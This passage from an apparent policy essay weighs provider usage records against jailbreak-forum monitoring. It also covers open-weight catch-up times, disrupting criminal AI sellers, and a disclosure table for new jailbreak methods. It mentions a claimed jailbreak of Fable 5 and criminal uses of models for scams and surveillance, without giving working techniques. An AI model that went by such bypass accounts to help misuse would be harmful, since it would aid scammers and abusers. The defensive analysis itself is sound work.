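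In some cases, company records clearly revealed misuse before other sources did. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a ChatGPT user who wrote about tactics for a covert influence operation. OpenAI then searched the open internet and found activity consistent with some of those tactics, aimed at people in China and at critics of the Chinese government abroad. Anthropic reports similar cases in weapons development. Governments, UN panels and outside investigators used to uncover such programmes from recovered hardware and public sources, but Anthropic learned of a group in Yemen developing rocket guidance software from the group's use of Claude. Monitoring jailbreak forums would have been unlikely to reveal either the influence operation or the rocket work.

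In another case, Anthropic used its records to check a claim that was already public. In June 2026 a researcher claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5. Anthropic examined the examples and concluded that the model had not produced some of them and that the others contained only general information from public sources, SecurityWeek reported. A wider review of recent use found no sign that anyone had obtained genuinely dangerous material. Someone watching forums could have tested the claim for days without being able to determine where the outputs came from. However, Anthropic was judging its own safeguards, and outsiders can't inspect the records it relied on.

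Sometimes people outside the AI company publish first. Anthropic's September report covers Russian-speaking spies who tampered with hotel Wi-Fi to reach guests' devices, but Microsoft had described the same method of theft in July. Microsoft could see the attack, and Anthropic could see how the attackers used AI to prepare and run it. Neither company's account shows which of them noticed the group first.

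Records add most to forum watching in cases of fraud, because the largest scam groups have little need of public forums. OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025) reports that within three months the company disrupted networks that probably operated from Cambodia, Myanmar and Nigeria. They used ChatGPT for scripts, impersonation, translation and messages to victims. In 2026 OpenAI banned another network in Cambodia that posed as a dating agency for young men in Indonesia. It used both staff typing requests into ChatGPT and an automated chatbot, and a victim would have had little chance of telling them apart.

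But each provider sees only its own part of an abuser's activity. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) points out that abusers rarely stick to one platform and may use different AI models at different stages.

Forum members know that providers watch them. In the conversations Dupont and colleagues read, experienced members agreed that OpenAI and Anthropic cooperated with the police, and warned others that online models were never truly private. This fear probably deters some people. It also gives the most careful ones a reason to move to open-weight models, so records may gradually include fewer of the people defenders most want to find.

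Forums and providers' records are therefore most useful together. Someone watching forums can report a new jailbreak or an advertisement for stolen keys to the provider, which can check its records to see whether anyone is using the jailbreak or the keys. The provider can then tell the watcher whether use is growing, without revealing private conversations. Most of this sharing now depends on private contracts and goodwill.

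### How long a block can last

Even a perfect block on a commercial model works only until people can do the same thing elsewhere. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that the best open-weight model was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models in December 2026. In October, the research group Epoch AI put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months.

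Suppose a provider releases a model with a dangerous new ability and blocks its misuse from the first day. The block gives defenders about 90 days if the average gap applies to that ability, or about 200 days if the cybersecurity gap applies. Both are shorter than the 378 days the EU needed for its ban.

These gaps come from benchmark scores, so the gap for a particular kind of misuse may be longer or shorter. For some kinds it is already zero. When Anthropic investigated the Fable 5 bypass, it found that Kimi K2.7, an earlier model in the same series as Raschka's open-weight leader, could identify the same vulnerabilities and produce the same demonstration. Blocking the technique on Fable 5 would have done little to stop someone willing to switch models. Defenders can also have more time than the gap suggests, because the best open-weight models need expensive hardware and many casual abusers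 will not go to the trouble of running them.

A ban has the same limit. Anthropic closed the account of a consultant who had used Claude to build a mass surveillance system for Mali's intelligence service. By then the system was running on the service's own premises with local models, so the ban stopped further design work but did not affect the finished system.

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner proposes using this delay to make society less vulnerable. She calls the delay an adaptation buffer. It begins when experts can clearly foresee a dangerous ability and ends when that ability is widely available. She observes that training the most advanced model keeps getting more expensive, while reproducing any fixed level of ability gets rapidly cheaper. Trying to keep a dangerous ability out of everyone's hands forever would therefore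 require increasingly intrusive controls and would become less effective over time.

For cyberattacks, Toner suggests helping power and water operators improve their security, building new abilities into defensive software, and planning for recovery. For biological attacks, her examples include screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment, and developing broader vaccines. She offers these as illustrations and says she is not an expert in either field. Defenders can gain more time to prepare by forecasting dangerous abilities sooner and by delaying their spread for a limited time.

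People who favour strict control reply that a single attack with a biological weapon could kill thousands or millions, so a defence that is merely likely to be ready in time is not good enough. Toner accepts most of their premises, including that some people will attempt such attacks, but argues that indefinite control would fail anyway. Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* supports her on the difficulty of control. It argues that controlling nuclear weapons took decades of diplomacy, continuing investment and even military confrontation, and was somewhat enforceable only because the weapons need enriched uranium. There is no equivalent material to control once people can download an AI model.

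The risks Toner herself lists are more troubling for her proposal. AI may advance so fast that several threats arrive together. Someone may find a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation more dangerous, which would leave no buffer. Organisations such as power companies may also be unable to change quickly enough, and the figures for 2026 strengthen this last objection. Toner wrote that an ability that once needed a world-class computing cluster could run on a laptop, often only a couple of years later. That is a stricter end point than the release of an open-weight model, but well-funded criminals don't have to wait for a version that runs on a laptop.

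Acting on an early warning is still a sound idea for new AI abilities. It helps much less against persuasive scam messages or fake nudes, because existing open-weight models can already produce them and defenders no longer have time to prepare before the ability is widely available.

### Disrupting sellers and forums

Defenders can also target the people who spread a method. Dupont and colleagues suggest identifying a forum's most important innovators and respected members, mapping their contacts, and concentrating limited police resources on them. They also suggest discrediting established sellers, flooding markets with bogus products, and planting stories about criminals who got caught because they used AI.

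Nobody has tested these ideas on AI misuse, but there is some reason to expect them to work, because distrust is already common. Forum members worry that a criminal AI service might be a police trap or might secretly copy whatever they steal. Hughes and colleagues add that criminals have poor ways of sharing information and lack outside investors, so they have little protection from setbacks a legitimate company could survive.

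But bogus products and planted stories would also mislead the people watching the forum. They rely on members' reviews to tell working methods from scams, and would no longer know which reviews were genuine. Journalists might repeat the false stories as fact. The markets are already full of fraudulent products, so adding more may change little, and buyers might move to private groups with stricter vetting. Any police force that tries this should start with one market, record what it planted, and tell the organisations that monitor that market.

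The evidence for arrests and takedowns is better, though it comes from an older trade, services that knock websites offline for a fee. *Booting the Booters* (Collier, Thomas and colleagues, 2019) analysed five years of measurements of these attacks. Publicised court cases had no consistent effect, and taking down a single service reduced attacks only briefly. When the forum HackForums closed its market for these services, attacks fell worldwide for 13 weeks. An FBI operation in December 2018 that combined takedowns with arrests cut attacks by a third for at least ten weeks.

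The total number of attacks fell, so the broad operations reduced crime for a time as well as moving some of it to other sellers. Whether AI misuse would respond the same way depends on what users need from a seller. An attack service has to keep its servers running, so a seizure stops it, and a wrapper service is similar. But a downloaded model keeps working after its distributor is arrested, and hobbyists who lose one forum can take their files to another, as the makers of face-swapped pornography did after Reddit expelled them.

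A ten-week delay would still help a defender who had another measure nearly ready. In the table above, a new filter that took 18 days came five days too late after a 23-day warning. If a takedown delayed mainstream abuse by ten weeks, the filter would be in place 65 days early. The police would need to have a case prepared already, because an investigation that started with the warning would take far too long.

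### Warning people without advertising the method

A public warning may teach the method to people who had never heard of it. This worry is reasonable because people adopt methods faster when they can see others' results, but the record is mixed. Vice's report on DeepNude led the developer to withdraw it, though copies kept circulating. WormGPT's seller blamed the press for its closure, and one forum member told others that its author had left after the security news site KrebsOnSecurity exposed his identity. These cases suggest that naming a seller has a different effect from promoting a product, but they don't show whether publicity caused more abuse than it prevented.

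Anthropic's draft scale for rating jailbreaks helps to define the risk. It scores four things: how much the jailbreak adds to what an attacker can already do, how many kinds of task it works on, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily someone can find it. On the last of these, a technique that a trusted reporter keeps confidential scores zero, and one that is already public scores the maximum. Publishing a little-known jailbreak therefore makes it more severe on this scale, but keeping quiet about one that is already easy to find protects almost nobody.

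The scale covers cybersecurity and is only a draft, but the same reasoning supports a general rule that defenders should share the full method only with those who can block it and tell everyone else only what they need to protect themselves.

| Situation | Whom to tell, and when | What to tell them |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody has confirmed that the method works | Only the analysts checking it | Everything collected so far |
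| The method works, few people know it, and someone can block it | The provider, platform or bank concerned, on the same day | Full details, in private |
| Likely victims can protect themselves | Those people, once the block is in place or after ten days, whichever is sooner. If abuse has begun, at once | What the deception looks like and how to respond, without naming tools or sellers |
| The method is already widely known | The public, at once | The same |
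| The method runs on an open-weight model, so nobody can patch it | Platforms, web hosts, police and victim support groups, as soon as someone confirms it | The harm to expect and how to limit it, and never working instructions in public |

The ten-day limit matches the upper end of Anthropic's estimate for adjusting a filter. It keeps a slow company from delaying a warning indefinitely, though a watcher might extend it if a fix is nearly ready and nobody is using the method yet.

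The rule supports public warnings about fraud more strongly than warnings about fake sexual images. Someone who knows that a caller's face may be fake can hang up and ring a known number. But a pupil can do almost nothing to stop a classmate with a nudify app from making a picture, so announcing publicly that such apps exist gives potential victims little protection and may give potential abusers an idea. Schools need to know how to respond when a pupil reports an image, and app stores and web hosts need the names of the nudify products they carry.
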